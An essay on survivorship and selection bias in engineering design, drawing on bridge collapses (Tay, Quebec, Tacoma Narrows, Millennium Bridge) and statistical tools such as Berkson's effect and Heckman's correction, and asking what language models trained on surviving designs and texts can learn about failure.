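The engineers at Quebec lacked knowledge that nobody yet had, but those at Tacoma Narrows had lost knowledge that their predecessors had used. Wind had been wrecking suspension bridges since 1818. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied those failures systematically before designing his own bridges, and added stiffening trusses and diagonal stay cables to hold the deck still. In 1894 the US Army still asked a board of its Corps of Engineers to consider wind pressure and oscillation in long suspension bridges. But Brady, citing Sibly and Walker, reports that Roebling's precautions worked so well that by the 1900s failure through movement in the wind seemed very unlikely. Designers dropped the stays as redundant and made the decks shallower. In the 1930s they also made the decks narrower, because many new bridges were in remote places where two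 lanes were enough.

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, which opened in 1940, went further than any of them. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, wanted a slender and elegant deck for a span of more than half a mile. Brady compares it with the George Washington Bridge in New York, which had stood since 1931. Their ratios of span to deck depth were similar, so an engineer who checked only that ratio would have found a reassuring precedent. But the span at Tacoma was 72 times the width of the deck, more than double the ratio in New York, and the deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 in New York. The Engineer's *This week in 1941 failure of the Tacoma Narrows bridge* explains that the deck also had solid plate girders along its sides instead of open trusses, so the wind could not blow through and had to pass above and below.

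The bridge fell four months after it opened, in a wind of 42 miles per hour. The Quebec commissioners had estimated that a wind of nearly 90 miles per hour produces a pressure of 25 pounds per square foot. Pressure grows with the square of the speed, so 42 miles per hour gives only about 5 pounds, roughly a sixth of even Cooper's reduced wind load. A static calculation treats the wind as a steady push, and a steady push of that size would not have damaged the bridge.

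What such a calculation misses is that a moving deck changes the forces that the air exerts on it. If θ is the angle by which the deck twists, a simplified equation for its motion is

Iθ̈ + (c − a)θ̇ + kθ = 0.

I is the deck's resistance to being set turning (a different quantity from the I in the column formula), k is its stiffness, and c is the damping that takes energy out of the motion. The energy that the wind feeds back in is a, which increases with wind speed for a deck of this shape. Every twist dies away while a is smaller than c, but once a exceeds c, even the smallest twist grows in proportion to e^((a−c)t/2I), without a gust or a strong wind. Engineers call this aeroelastic instability. A static calculation misses it because nothing moves, so θ̇ is zero and the term containing a and c disappears. The wind speed at which the instability begins is roughly proportional to the deck's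 width times its natural twisting frequency, so a narrow deck that twists easily becomes unstable in a lighter wind. Weight helps prevent the instability, because a heavy deck pulls the cables tight and is harder to set in motion.

Experts did not agree on this account at once. *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941), the report of the federal board of inquiry, attributed the collapse in general terms to the random action of turbulent wind. WSDOT's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* treats that finding as a partial answer. Bridgeforum's *Bridge Failure Database* now lists aerodynamic instability and too little stiffness in bending and twisting, under the heading "Limited knowledge". That heading is only partly right, because engineers had no theory of the instability but had known for over a century that wind could destroy flexible decks. They also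 had warnings from several new bridges. Wind moved the Golden Gate Bridge slightly, and the Thousand Islands Bridge enough to threaten it.

Older bridges were safe at least partly because they were wide and heavy, and they were built that way to carry traffic. This makes the constraint hard to infer from survivors, even with the methods of Scobee and Sastry, which look for cheap options that nobody took. Steel is expensive, so a series of heavy, wide decks might suggest that something is wrong with light, narrow ones, but the need for many lanes is enough to explain the same decks. When a bridge needed only two lanes, designers no longer had that reason to make it wide, and it lost the protection that width had provided.

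### Petroski's forecast and the Millennium Bridge

Sibly and Walker suggested that a gap in communication between generations of engineers might explain why the collapses in their series came about thirty years apart, but they offered the timing only as "a point for discussion". In 1993 Petroski extended the pattern, forecasting that the next major failure would come around 2000, most likely in a cable-stayed bridge, where straight cables run directly from the towers to the deck.

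He had good reasons for that choice. Engineers had first intended cable-stayed bridges for spans of up to 1,200 feet, but by the 1990s the spans were approaching 3,000 feet. The cables of many bridges had started to vibrate in wind, often when it rained. On the Dong Ting Lake Bridge in China, they swung by as much as four feet. Yet no completed cable-stayed bridge collapsed catastrophically. Engineers tied cables together and fitted dampers, which reduced the movement to acceptable levels.

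Petroski found his failure among footbridges instead. London's Millennium Bridge, a very shallow suspension bridge, opened in June 2000 and closed three days later because it swayed alarmingly from side to side. The Passerelle Solferino in Paris, an arch bridge, had closed on its opening day the year before for the same reason. A person who takes two steps a second pushes down on the deck twice a second but pushes it to each side only once. Footbridge designers had allowed for the vertical force and ignored the sideways one. This did no harm as long as a bridge's natural sideways frequency was well away from that of the walkers' sideways push, but in both new bridges the two were close. Once the deck began to move, people fell into step with it to keep their balance, which pushed it harder and made more of them fall into step.

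Before the Solferino bridge opened, it passed a test in which 150 people danced on it to a beat chosen to reveal this kind of weakness. Crowds had already made the Auckland Harbour Bridge sway sideways in 1975 and the Golden Gate Bridge in 1987, but footbridge designers regarded these as oddities of road bridges. Older footbridges had a sideways frequency that walkers did not excite, although no one had required it.

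The Millennium Bridge is an excellent example of Sibly and Walker's mechanism, but a much weaker example of a successful forecast. Petroski had named another type of bridge, and this one did not fall. It reopened in 2002 after engineers had fitted dampers. Petroski wrote in American Scientist that the footbridges fulfilled the prediction. Two years later, in the AISC magazine, he said only that the closure could be interpreted as a major failure, and raised the possibility that the real failure was overdue.

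### Whether there is a thirty-year cycle

The intervals between the five dates are nearly equal, at 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. If the middle three dates had fallen at random in the 123 years between the first and last, the chance of all three landing within a year and a half of perfectly even spacing, as they did, would be about 1 in 11,500.

But Sibly and Walker chose their cases from a longer list, knowing the dates. If 18 suitable accidents had been scattered over the same period, the chance of finding three that fit would be about 4%. If all 143 accidents had been suitable and had fallen in those years, it would be about 91%. The number of candidates is unclear because it depends on what counts as the failure of a proven form. For example, the series leaves out the nineteenth-century suspension bridges that fell in the wind or under marching soldiers. Sibly's thesis also mainly covered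 the first four collapses, with only a brief discussion of Milford Haven at the end.

The later additions are even more flexible. After a road bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, Petroski said in Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of* that 2007 "might still be in the range". Brady reports that he later excluded it because the cause was undersized connecting plates rather than a new type of behaviour. His theory supports that decision, but the change shows how much room he had to decide afterwards. If swaying counts as failure, the Auckland bridge and several suspension bridges of the 1930s should count too, and the even spacing disappears. With an estimated 128 bridge failures a year in the United States alone, a notable one is easy to find near any given date. Petroski expects the next failure in the pattern around 2030, but a collapse that year would prove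 little unless someone had specified beforehand what type of bridge and what kind of failure would count.

The generational explanation fits Tacoma Narrows better than Quebec. Engineers at Tacoma Narrows had forgotten why Roebling stiffened his decks, but the man who approved the Quebec design was nearly seventy and among the most experienced bridge engineers on the continent.

### Extrapolation as a cause of failure

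Sibly and Walker's mechanism requires only that designers take a form beyond the range in which they know how it behaves, so it doesn't depend on the dates. The evidence that this happened at Quebec and Tacoma Narrows comes from drawings and measurements. The mechanism also agrees with a much larger catalogue of bridge failures by the German engineer Joachim Scheer. The Happy Pontist (2010) reports in *Failed Bridges* that Scheer found hardly any failure that more detailed calculation could have prevented. He judged that the engineers had either never considered some possibility or been grossly rash.

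Careful people using the accepted method can still build a bridge that falls, so care alone does not make it safe for designers to extrapolate from survivors. Blockley (1977), in *Analysis of Structural Failures*, assessed 23 major structural accidents and found human error of one kind or another to be the dominant reason, but the Quebec inquiry is the best evidence that carelessness is not the whole explanation. The commissioners blamed errors of judgment by Cooper and Szlapka and criticised the loose supervision on the site, but they explicitly ruled out neglect of duty, a desire to save money, and ignorance of what the profession commonly knew. The investigators at Tacoma Narrows likewise concluded that the bridge followed the accepted practice of its day.

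Sibly and Walker's evidence cannot show how often stretching a proven form leads to collapse. They selected bridges that had collapsed, which is the reverse of the usual problem with design datasets. To estimate the risk, they would also have needed the stretched bridges that held, just as Wald needed the number of planes that set out. Many stretched bridges have held. The Forth Bridge went far beyond earlier practice and still stands. Cable-stayed bridges grew to more than twice their intended span without a catastrophic collapse, apparently because engineers watched how the finished bridges moved and corrected them.

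A learned prior fitted to past bridges would not have separated the successes from the failures. A prior fitted in the 1880s would have rated the Forth Bridge, which succeeded, very improbable, and one fitted in 1939 would have rated the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which failed, about the same. Both ratings would have been low because hardly anyone had built such a bridge before, which is no evidence about whether it would stand.

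## Two views on supplying the missing tests: from texts, and from recorded failures

Engineers have since explained in print why the Forth Bridge stood and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell, and some people think that such writing can supply the tests missing from the design records. Accident investigators record causes, regulators list what they won't accept, and textbook authors explain the reasons. The furniture maker's spreadsheet has no column for the cigarette test, but that test probably appears many times in the training data of a language model trained on fire regulations. If the model could apply the test to a chair unlike any in the catalogue, the missing column would matter much less.

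Others trust neither the designs nor the texts. They want makers to record failed designs and repeat the tests on every new design.

### From the fall of the Tay Bridge to 56 pounds per square foot

British engineers' rule on wind pressure shows how much of what engineers learn from an accident ends up in regulation. Older bridges had needed no such rule. The Irish Times' *Collapse of the Tay Bridge* explains that stone and brick bridges were so heavy that wind added very little to the stress in them. Iron bridges were much lighter, so wind was a serious and largely unknown load.

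In October 1869 Thomas Bouch, who designed the Tay Bridge, asked the Chief Inspector of Railways, William Yolland, whether he had to allow for wind on open lattice girders with spans of up to 200 feet. Yolland replied that the Board of Trade, the department responsible for railway safety, did not require this. *Court of Inquiry Findings*, a history of the official inquiry, reproduces both letters and describes how Bouch then changed the design. He had planned fourteen spans of 200 feet for the high central section, but to save a pier he built eleven of 245 feet and two of 227, so Yolland's answer no longer covered the bridge. The answer had also been only about the girders, and the piers turned out to be the weak part.

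Bouch used a wind pressure of 10 pounds per square foot. According to *Wind Theory*, an analysis of the collapse, this was the lowest value anyone had recommended to him, and French and American engineers were using 40 to 50. The Astronomer Royal had suggested it for a different bridge, a suspension bridge over the Forth with a 1,600-foot span. He thought strong gusts were too narrow to press on all of such a span at once. He later told the inquiry that 40 pounds could act on an entire span of the Tay Bridge.

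The high section fell in a gale on 28 December 1879, and a train fell with it. The court of inquiry blamed the cross-bracing of the piers and its fastenings. It also criticised the supervision of the foundry and the speed of the trains, as the Open University's *5.13 Conclusion of the BoT enquiry* recounts. Yolland, who sat on the court despite his earlier advice, and the engineer William Barlow added that neither the Board of Trade nor the profession had any rule on wind pressure, and recommended that the Board make one.

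The inquiry missed part of the cause. Bolts held the bracing to lugs, small projections on the cast-iron columns, and tests after the collapse showed that the lower lugs were far too weak. The court blamed bad casting. The Open University blames stress concentration around the bolt holes, an effect engineers apparently did not yet understand, and thinks the bridge's own sideways movement had loosened the bracing. It also thinks fatigue may have been weakening the lugs. If so, a wind rule addresses only the last event in a longer process.

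By July 1880, according to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, the Board had appointed a committee of five, including Yolland and Barlow, to consider rules. The Engineer printed their report on 26 August 1881. The observatories' records of wind pressure disagreed widely. The highest at Glasgow was 47 pounds per square foot, but Bidston, near Liverpool, had recorded 90. So the committee also looked at survivors, the trains that had run for decades along exposed embankments in all weathers. A pressure of 30 to 40 pounds would overturn an ordinary carriage, and the committee asked the railway companies for cases of overturned carriages, which were rare. Like Wald's, the reasoning is sound because the committee knew what the survivors had been exposed to and what pressure would have overturned them.

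Under the committee's rules, the designer of a railway bridge assumes a wind pressure of 56 pounds per square foot and makes the bridge strong enough for four times the resulting load. Where only the bridge's weight keeps it from tipping over, twice the load is enough. The factor of four matters as much as the 56, because together they cover 224 pounds per square foot, well above the Bidston record. An engineer who kept the 56 but used a factor of 1.5 would cover only 84 pounds per square foot.

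Most of the other detail concerns girders, such as how much wind to allow for on the second girder behind an open lattice (28, 42 or 56 pounds, depending on how open the lattice is). For piers, the part that failed at the Tay, the committee only asked designers to follow the same rules as nearly as possible. None of the rules covers lugs, bolt holes, foundries, loose bracing or speeding trains. The committee left some things out deliberately. It declined to specify parapets, for example, because it did not want to "stereotype modes of construction".

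The committee also wanted its rules modified for low or sheltered bridges, and special consideration given to suspension bridges and other very long spans. Two members, the industrialist William Armstrong and the physicist George Stokes, added that nobody knew how wide the strongest gusts were. They asked for experiments, and thought the Board might relax the rules if the gusts proved narrow.

Benjamin Baker, one of the Forth Bridge's designers, found that wind exerted relatively less pressure on large surfaces than on small ones. It took more than twenty years to explain why. Thomas Stanton began experiments on wind pressure at Britain's National Physical Laboratory in 1902, as he records in *Experiments on Wind-Pressure*. *Wind Pressures*, a 1909 newspaper report, gives his explanation that gusts act more effectively on small areas.

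The number alone is therefore a poor guide to a very long bridge such as Quebec. The collapse there was caused by the latticing, not by Cooper's lower wind load. Someone who knew only that engineers had adopted 56 after a disaster would have objected to the wind load and could easily have approved the latticing. Reading the whole 1881 report would have shown them that a span of 1,800 feet needed separate treatment.

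This history is fairly encouraging for people who want to rely on texts, because the exceptions are in print and a model can learn them. But a number is easier to copy than its exceptions, so a model's training data probably contains "56 pounds" far more often than the paragraph that limits it. The model has to connect the number with that paragraph to judge a new bridge correctly.

### A danger that nobody asks about

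A model's answer may leave out a danger that the model could have identified if asked. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, imagines someone asking a future language model for a cheap, simple fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The design works, and he shares the plans online, where nobody can take them back. He never asks whether anyone could easily turn the generator into a bomb. The model would have answered yes, but his request didn't call for that information.

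Wentworth concludes that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on the user asking the right question. People can use a table saw safely because they can see what it might do to them. But powerful AI would be most valuable on problems too complicated for people to understand, where they are least likely to know what to ask. He would rather have the system's designers deal with a danger once than have every user remember it every time. If users overlook a serious danger in one design out of a thousand, the chance that they overlook none in 5,000 designs is below 1%.

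One commenter thinks this is too pessimistic, because accident rates have fallen for centuries as people learned how accidents happen. If people make one serious mistake in the first decade and half as many in each later decade, they will make only two in total. This is a good argument about table saw accidents, but it is much less reassuring when a single mistake could let anyone build a nuclear weapon.

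Another commenter sees the scenario as misuse. On this view, the model did what its user wanted and the harm came from giving everyone a dangerous technology, so the remedy would be to restrict access to the model. Someone replies that a small group of well-meaning users could publish the same plans, because they might not think of the question either. Someone else objects that a bomb also requires materials and a lot of electricity, and that governments watch for both. This objection makes the example less realistic but doesn't affect the argument about questions.

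The most useful reply for design is a proposal called consent-based helpfulness. The system would carry out a request only when it believed that the user wanted the result and understood its consequences. In the fusion case, it would keep talking to the user until he understood and accepted the consequences for society. The same commenter also considers a system that infers people's values and acts on them directly, but worries that it could pursue a flawed approximation of those values, become too confident to accept correction, or manipulate the user. For ordinary engineering, a simpler system could be enough, such as a model that lists how similar designs have failed, whether or not the user asks.

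Even then, the user has to be able to judge the answer. If it wrongly describes the generator as harmless, a user who can't check the reasons is no better off for having asked. Bouch did ask the responsible official about wind, but the answer applied to girders of up to 200 feet, and Bouch then changed the spans. A model that answers one question at a time could fail a designer in the same way unless it rechecks its earlier answers whenever the design changes.

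### Authors who missed the danger

Another comment under Wentworth's post concerns who writes the texts. Suppose that every simple fusion reactor can become a bomb, and that 99% of the people who invent one realise this and keep quiet. The other 1% miss the danger and write articles that begin "To make a fusion reactor". A language model that continues those words will imitate the 1%.

This result depends on almost complete silence. Let n be the share of inventors who notice the danger and u the fraction of those who publish anyway, and assume that everyone who misses it publishes. The share of articles by authors who missed the danger is then

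(1 − n) / (1 − n + nu).

With n = 0.99 and u = 0, this is 100%. If just one in a hundred of the inventors who noticed publishes anyway, it drops to about 50%, and those inventors would probably include a warning.

The commenter extends the argument to radiation leaks and to reactors that explode when the materials aren't pure enough. The argument is weaker there because an inventor who notices a leak has little reason to hide it and can fix the design or warn others. Silence would also do some good by keeping bad designs out of print. Suppose half of all designs have a flaw, and inventors notice nine flaws in ten and withhold those designs. Only about 9% of the published designs are then flawed. But the inventors who published them didn't know about the flaws, so the articles used to train a model would present every flawed design as sound.

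One suggestion in the discussion is to label each training text with its year and subject, then ask the model for, say, a peer-reviewed physics paper from 2040. This might exclude cranks and novelists, as its proposer intended, but it would not separate writers who saw a danger from those who missed it, because no label records that difference. Accident reports are a better remedy because their writers know what went wrong, but they cover only accidents that have already happened.

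The comment also assumes a model that only continues text. Developers now train language models further to answer questions, so a request for a design need not resemble the first line of an article. This extra training may weaken the effect, but it does not add the warnings missing from the texts.

### Failures that never reach print

Texts are also filtered, because researchers and journals prefer results that worked. Lee (2026) argues in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* that this literature gives language models a distorted picture of science, in which most experiments succeed, so they may misjudge which lines of research are promising.

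There is strong evidence that the literature is skewed. Lee cites Scheel and colleagues, who compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the result. The ordinary papers reported positive results 96% of the time, and the Registered Reports 44%. If both groups tested equally plausible ideas and every positive result was published, only about one negative result in thirty was published. This estimate is rough because researchers may choose Registered Reports for their more doubtful ideas, and can sometimes turn a negative result into a positive one by changing the analysis.

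The step from a skewed literature to skewed models is less certain. Lee reports no experiments on it but proposes giving language models the plans of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, asking how likely each trial was to succeed, and comparing the answers with the outcomes. The objection also mainly concerns how often things fail. A model can learn how a latticed column buckles from a single inquiry report, even if it has no data on how many such columns have buckled. That is enough to raise a warning about a new design, but not to judge how much weight the warning should get when comparing that design with a cheaper one that has a different weakness.

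Large structures are a partial exception to Lee's argument, because governments investigate their collapses in public. But many US states don't answer New York's questionnaire about failed bridges, and a manufacturer has even less reason to report that a prototype broke in its workshop. A model trained on texts will probably contain much more information about famous disasters than about the ordinary failures that make up most of a survival filter.

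### Recording failures and running the tests again

Lee wants researchers to publish their failures and sort them into three types: those due to a flawed method, those where a sound experiment gave a negative result, and those where nobody can tell. Makers could sort broken chairs similarly. One chair breaks because an apprentice glued it badly, another because its legs were too thin, and a third for unknown reasons. Only the second is clear evidence against thin legs. A record that lumps the three together has the same defect as the label "discontinued" in the furniture maker's spreadsheet. Lee expects unclassified records to help a model less than classified ones, and admits that intellectual property, competition and the extra work discourage people from sharing failures.

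Even good records describe old designs. The case for rerunning the tests is that they check the new design itself, even if it resembles nothing in the catalogue. They can also reveal a weakness that nobody understands. The engineers who examined the Tay Bridge did not know about stress concentration, so no text of the time could have warned them about the bolt holes. But pulling on a lug until it broke would have shown that it was too weak, as it did after the collapse. The Open University concludes that engineers should test materials before using them in a critical structure, and write the tests into the contract. Parliament went some way towards this with the Forth Bridge. According to the Open University, it told the Board of Trade to inspect the work directly at every stage, so the bridge did not have to rely on a rule about wind alone.

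Testing is limited mainly because a test usually finds only the failures it was built to find. The Tay Bridge passed an official inspection in February 1878, over three days of good weather. The inspector wrote that he would like to come back and watch a train cross in a high wind. The inspection also came too early to find bracing that worked loose over the following months. Simulations and laboratory models have the same limit. *Wind Pressures* contrasts the gusts of real wind with steady laboratory currents. A steady current could not have shown why large surfaces receive relatively less pressure than small ones.

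Rare failures are hard to detect even with the right test. To be 95% confident that a new type of bridge has an annual failure rate no higher than the estimated one in 4,700, engineers would need about 14,000 bridge-years of service without a failure, such as 1,400 bridges standing for a decade.

An optimiser can turn a small gap in the tests into a serious one. Suppose the chair maker's only strength test is a weight that presses straight down on the seat. The rails between the legs carry almost none of that weight, so an optimiser looking for the lightest chair that passes would remove them. The chair would then fold sideways when someone leaned over. The gap did no harm before because makers fitted rails out of habit. Tests that were adequate for traditional chairs can therefore be inadequate for an optimiser's chairs, even if the maker reruns all of them.

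Somebody has to think of the missing test. This is the problem Wentworth raised, that nobody checks whether a generator could become a bomb until the possibility occurs to them. Texts could help even if models can't be trusted to judge a design. A model would only have to list the ways similar things have failed or caused harm, and engineers could then test for each. To find dangers that nobody has written about, they would still need some tests that aren't aimed at a known failure, such as loading a part until it breaks to see what gives way first.

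## When the filter acted on a property the dataset does not record

Good glue helps a chair pass the load test, but the furniture maker's spreadsheet has no column for glue. What a model can learn about the test therefore depends on how glue quality varied with the recorded dimensions among the chairs that makers tried.

### The distribution of survivors

Let x be the recorded description of a design and u the unrecorded property. Makers propose the description x with probability p₀(x), and among proposals with that description the unrecorded property has the distribution p₀(u | x). Let s(x, u) be the chance that a design with both gets through the survival filter. The share of all proposals that have x and u and also survive is then p₀(x) p₀(u | x) s(x, u). Since the dataset doesn't show u, we add this up over every value of u, which gives p₀(x) times

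s̄(x) = Σᵤ p₀(u | x) s(x, u).

This sum is the average pass rate of designs with the description x. To make the shares of survivors add up to 1, we divide by the pass rate of all proposals together, Z = Σₓ p₀(x) s̄(x):

p(x | survived) = p₀(x) s̄(x) / Z.

A learned prior fitted to enough survivors approaches this distribution. It has the same form as the earlier product m(x)s(x), but the second factor is now the average of s(x, u) over the unrecorded property u, weighted by p₀(u | x). Although s(x, u) depends on the designs and tests themselves, the weights may reflect only what makers used to do.

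The most favourable case is when x determines u. An airfoil's coordinates fix its shape, and therefore its lift at a given speed and angle. If a wing has to reach a certain lift, the average has a single term, and s̄(x) is the true pass rate of that shape whoever proposes it. A shape that always fails will be missing from the survivors, and would also fail if an optimiser proposed it. The filter is visible in x, as people who hold the first view expect. A model still has to separate the pass rate from how often each shape is proposed, and it may have too few examples to learn how lift depends on shape, but a change in makers' habits cannot make the pass rates wrong.

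In another case, u was correlated with x because of makers' habits. Suppose makers used thick legs and good glue together because both belonged to their expensive range. Thick-legged chairs then survive more often, and a prior fitted to the catalogue favours thick legs. The prior works as long as the habit lasts, but a new maker could use cheap glue with thick legs. If p₁(u | x) describes the new maker's practice, the pass rate becomes Σᵤ p₁(u | x) s(x, u), and the old survivors contain no information about p₁.

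The filter can also leave no trace in the recorded descriptions. Suppose 40% of glue batches are bad, whatever the shape of the chair, and every chair with bad glue falls apart. The average pass rate is then 60% for every x, which cancels against Z, so p(x | survived) = p₀(x). A model that reproduced the catalogue perfectly would design chairs that fall apart 40% of the time. The trace vanishes only if u is independent of x and the test depends on u alone. If heavy chairs needed better glue than light ones, bad glue would remove more of the heavy ones, and their scarcity would be a faint sign of the test.

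A property can belong to more than one of these cases. The thickness of a bridge deck partly determines its stiffness through physics, and the rest of the stiffness depends on how engineers usually arrange the steel.

### A deck whose stiffness nobody recorded

Suppose engineers propose heavy and light bridge decks equally often, and the dataset records only whether a deck is heavy or light. Each deck must pass a wind test, which depends on its stiffness. Stiff decks pass 95% of the time and flexible ones 10%. The engineers habitually make 90% of heavy decks stiff, but only 20% of light ones.

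The pass rate of heavy decks is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 86.5%, and that of light decks is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 27%.

| | Heavy decks | Light decks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposals | 50% | 50% |
| Stiff, among proposals | 90% | 20% |
| Pass rate | 86.5% | 27% |
| Share of survivors | 76% | 24% |
| Stiff, among survivors | 99% | 70% |

A model fitted to the survivors will propose heavy decks 76% of the time. If engineers build its proposals as they always have, the pass rate is 0.76 × 0.865 + 0.24 × 0.27, or about 72%. The original proposals passed only 57% of the time, so the model has learned something useful. But more than a quarter of its decks fail, even though every deck in its training data passed.

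Part of this shortfall is luck. Some survivors were flexible decks that happened to pass, so even exact copies of the survivors, stiffness included, would pass only about 88% of the time. The model loses the other 16 percentage points because it copies the survivors' weight but not their stiffness. Among light survivors, 70% are stiff, but a new light deck has only the usual 20% chance of being stiff.

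Filtering again helps up to a point. If engineers test the model's decks and fit a second model to those that pass, the second model will propose heavy decks 91% of the time, and 81% of its decks will pass. Further rounds bring the pass rate closer to 86.5% but never above it, because that is the pass rate for heavy decks and the model can select decks only by weight.

Suppose an optimiser must find cheap decks that are probable under the learned prior. Heavy decks are more probable, and the cheapest way to make a deck heavy might be to pour ballast along the middle, where it adds almost no stiffness. If only 20% of the optimiser's heavy decks are stiff, their pass rate drops to 27%, the same as for light decks. A heavy deck is still 3.2 times as probable as a light one under the prior, and the wind test is the same, but a smaller proportion of heavy decks are stiff, and the dataset never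 contained that proportion.

The damage depends on how the optimiser adds weight. If a share q of its heavy decks is stiff, its heavy decks pass at a rate of 0.10 + 0.85q. An optimiser that added weight by deepening the girders might raise q above 90% and do better than the old engineers. But the prior does not favour deeper girders over ballast, and if ballast is cheaper, the objective favours ballast.

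Keeping the rejected decks would not solve this problem. A surrogate trained on every proposal, with a label for pass or fail, would learn the rates 86.5% and 27%. Those rates are correct for decks built in the old way, but the surrogate would also predict 86.5% for a deck full of ballast. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, distinguish selection bias from confounding, and both are present here. Selection bias arises because the outcome or its causes affect which cases enter the data. Confounding arises because an omitted variable affects both the recorded feature and the outcome. Here, the omitted variable is the engineers' choice of deep girders, which made a deck both heavy and stiff. This confounding would mislead an optimiser even without a survival filter.

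### Correlations that the filter creates

In the deck example, weight and stiffness were already correlated before the test. A filter can also create a correlation between previously unrelated properties. Suppose the furniture maker builds 400 prototypes, choosing the legs and the glue independently. Either thick legs or strong glue alone gives a chair a good chance of passing the load test.

| Prototype | Built | Passed |
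|---|---|---|
| Thick legs, strong glue | 100 | 90 |
| Thick legs, weak glue | 100 | 90 |
| Thin legs, strong glue | 100 | 90 |
| Thin legs, weak glue | 100 | 10 |

Among the prototypes, half of the chairs have strong glue, regardless of leg thickness. Among the survivors, half of the thick-legged chairs have strong glue, but 90% of the thin-legged ones do. This difference arose because the test removed most of the chairs with both thin legs and weak glue, not because anyone matched strong glue to thin legs.

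This is Berkson's effect, after the physician and statistician Joseph Berkson, who described it in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946). His example was two diseases that are independent in the general population but correlated among hospital patients. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, explain that such correlations arise from looking only at cases that share an effect of both properties. In their example, a gene variant and smoking both cause heart disease and are otherwise unrelated. A heart patient without the variant is more likely to smoke than one with it, because something else must have caused the disease. *Jumping to Conclusions* gives a more everyday example. Height and jumping ability are unrelated in the general population, but a short person who can't jump probably doesn't play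 competitive volleyball, so selection makes the two correlated among players.

If the spreadsheet doesn't record glue, Berkson's effect hides the danger of thin legs. If the surviving chairs were tested again with the same chances as before, the thick-legged ones would pass 90% of the time and the thin-legged ones 82%, so leg thickness would seem to matter little. But a new thin-legged chair, with glue chosen at random as before, would pass only 50% of the time. The thin-legged chairs in the catalogue do well because of their glue, which a designer working from the catalogue wouldn't know to copy.

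Berkson's correlations are often negative, as in this example, but they need not be. A convenient measure is the odds ratio: the odds of strong glue among thick-legged chairs, divided by the odds of strong glue among thin-legged chairs. An odds ratio of 1 means there is no association. Write s₁₁ for the pass rate of chairs with both thick legs and strong glue, s₀₀ for those with neither, s₁₀ for those with only thick legs, and s₀₁ for those with only strong glue. Then

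odds ratio among survivors = odds ratio among proposals × s₁₁s₀₀ / (s₁₀s₀₁).

For the chairs, the factor is 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.9) = 1/9. It is below 1 because each feature can replace the other. If a chair needed both features to pass, so that s₁₁ was 0.9 and the other three rates were 0.1, the factor would be 9, and thick legs would be positively correlated with strong glue. The factor is exactly 1 when the pass rate is a product of one term for the legs and one for the glue, as when the maker tests them separately and the two results are independent. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, which connects the question to *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*. (A "collider" is a variable that two others influence, such as whether a chair passes.) Whether a filter creates a correlation therefore depends on how the properties combine in the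 test, which is often what an engineer wants to find out.

The wind test on the decks depended on stiffness alone, so it also leaves the odds ratio unchanged. Among the proposals, the odds of being stiff were 9 to 1 for heavy decks and 1 to 4 for light ones, a ratio of 36. Among the survivors, both odds are much higher, but their ratio is still 36. An engineer who measured the stiffness of the surviving decks could therefore learn how closely designers had tied stiffness to weight, without seeing any failed decks. Bareinboim and colleagues treat this as a general result. When selection depends only on the outcome, which here is stiffness, researchers can recover the odds ratio from the selected cases, though not the underlying probabilities.

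Berkson's effect can support the first view when the dataset records both properties. If the spreadsheet had a column for glue, it would show 90 chairs in each of three groups and only 10 in the fourth, which combines thin legs and weak glue. A prior learned from it would correctly avoid that combination. But the same gap would appear if the maker had seldom combined thin legs with weak glue, because data on survivors alone do not distinguish rejected designs from untried ones.

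The correlation also persists when items are selected by a consequence of the property. Hernán and colleagues show that two causes of heart disease remain correlated among people who take a medicine prescribed for it, because having the disease leads people to take the medicine. Similarly, a museum that bought chairs at random from the maker's catalogue would own thin-legged chairs with unusually strong glue, even though its curators had never tested a chair.

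### What someone has to know to undo selection

Since the 1970s, statisticians have studied when they can safely ignore why data are missing. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, gives the weakest general conditions. The central one is that the data are "missing at random", which means roughly that the chance of a gap depends only on values the analyst can see. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* distinguishes three situations, which can be illustrated with a column of breaking loads for chairs. If coffee spilled on a random tenth of the column, the data are missing completely at random. If the maker never measured chairs above 8 kg, the data are missing at random, because the gaps depend on the recorded weight. If the maker erased the loads that were embarrassingly low, the data are missing not at random.

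A survival filter usually resembles the erased loads, except that it removes the whole row. Even a filter that depended only on recorded features would distort a learned prior, because it changes how common each description is, but it would do less harm to a surrogate. If shops rejected chairs only for their thick legs, the remaining thick-legged chairs would still show correctly how much load such chairs can bear.

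Anyone who knows the average pass rate of each description can undo the selection by dividing each description's share of the survivors by its pass rate, which gives the relative proportions among the proposals. For the decks, 76.2/0.865 and 23.8/0.27 are both about 88, so engineers must have proposed heavy and light decks equally often. Wald did the same when he divided the share of planes that returned with one hit by their chance of surviving it. The division can't recover a design that never passed, because it left no survivors to count. The method also requires the pass rates to be known or estimated. Bareinboim and colleagues observe that many methods in statistics and machine learning assume the chance of selection can be modeled, which is often impossible in practice.

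#### Heckman's correction

The economist James Heckman developed a way to estimate the missing correction when at least part of the record survives. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, studied what determines women's wages and working hours, but he could observe wages only for women with jobs. A woman takes a job if the wage she could earn exceeds the value she places on her time, so working women are not a random sample.

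In simplified notation, let y = βx + e be the outcome, and suppose we observe it only when γz + v > 0. The variables z influence selection, and e and v are the parts of the outcome and the selection that no recorded variable explains. If e and v follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and v has a standard deviation of 1, then the average outcome among the observed cases is

βx + ρσλ, with λ = φ(γz)/Φ(γz).

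Here σ is the standard deviation of e, φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and Φ(γz) is the probability of being observed. The extra term is the bias. It is zero if e and v are uncorrelated, and it is large for cases that were unlikely to be selected, because they needed an unusually favourable v.

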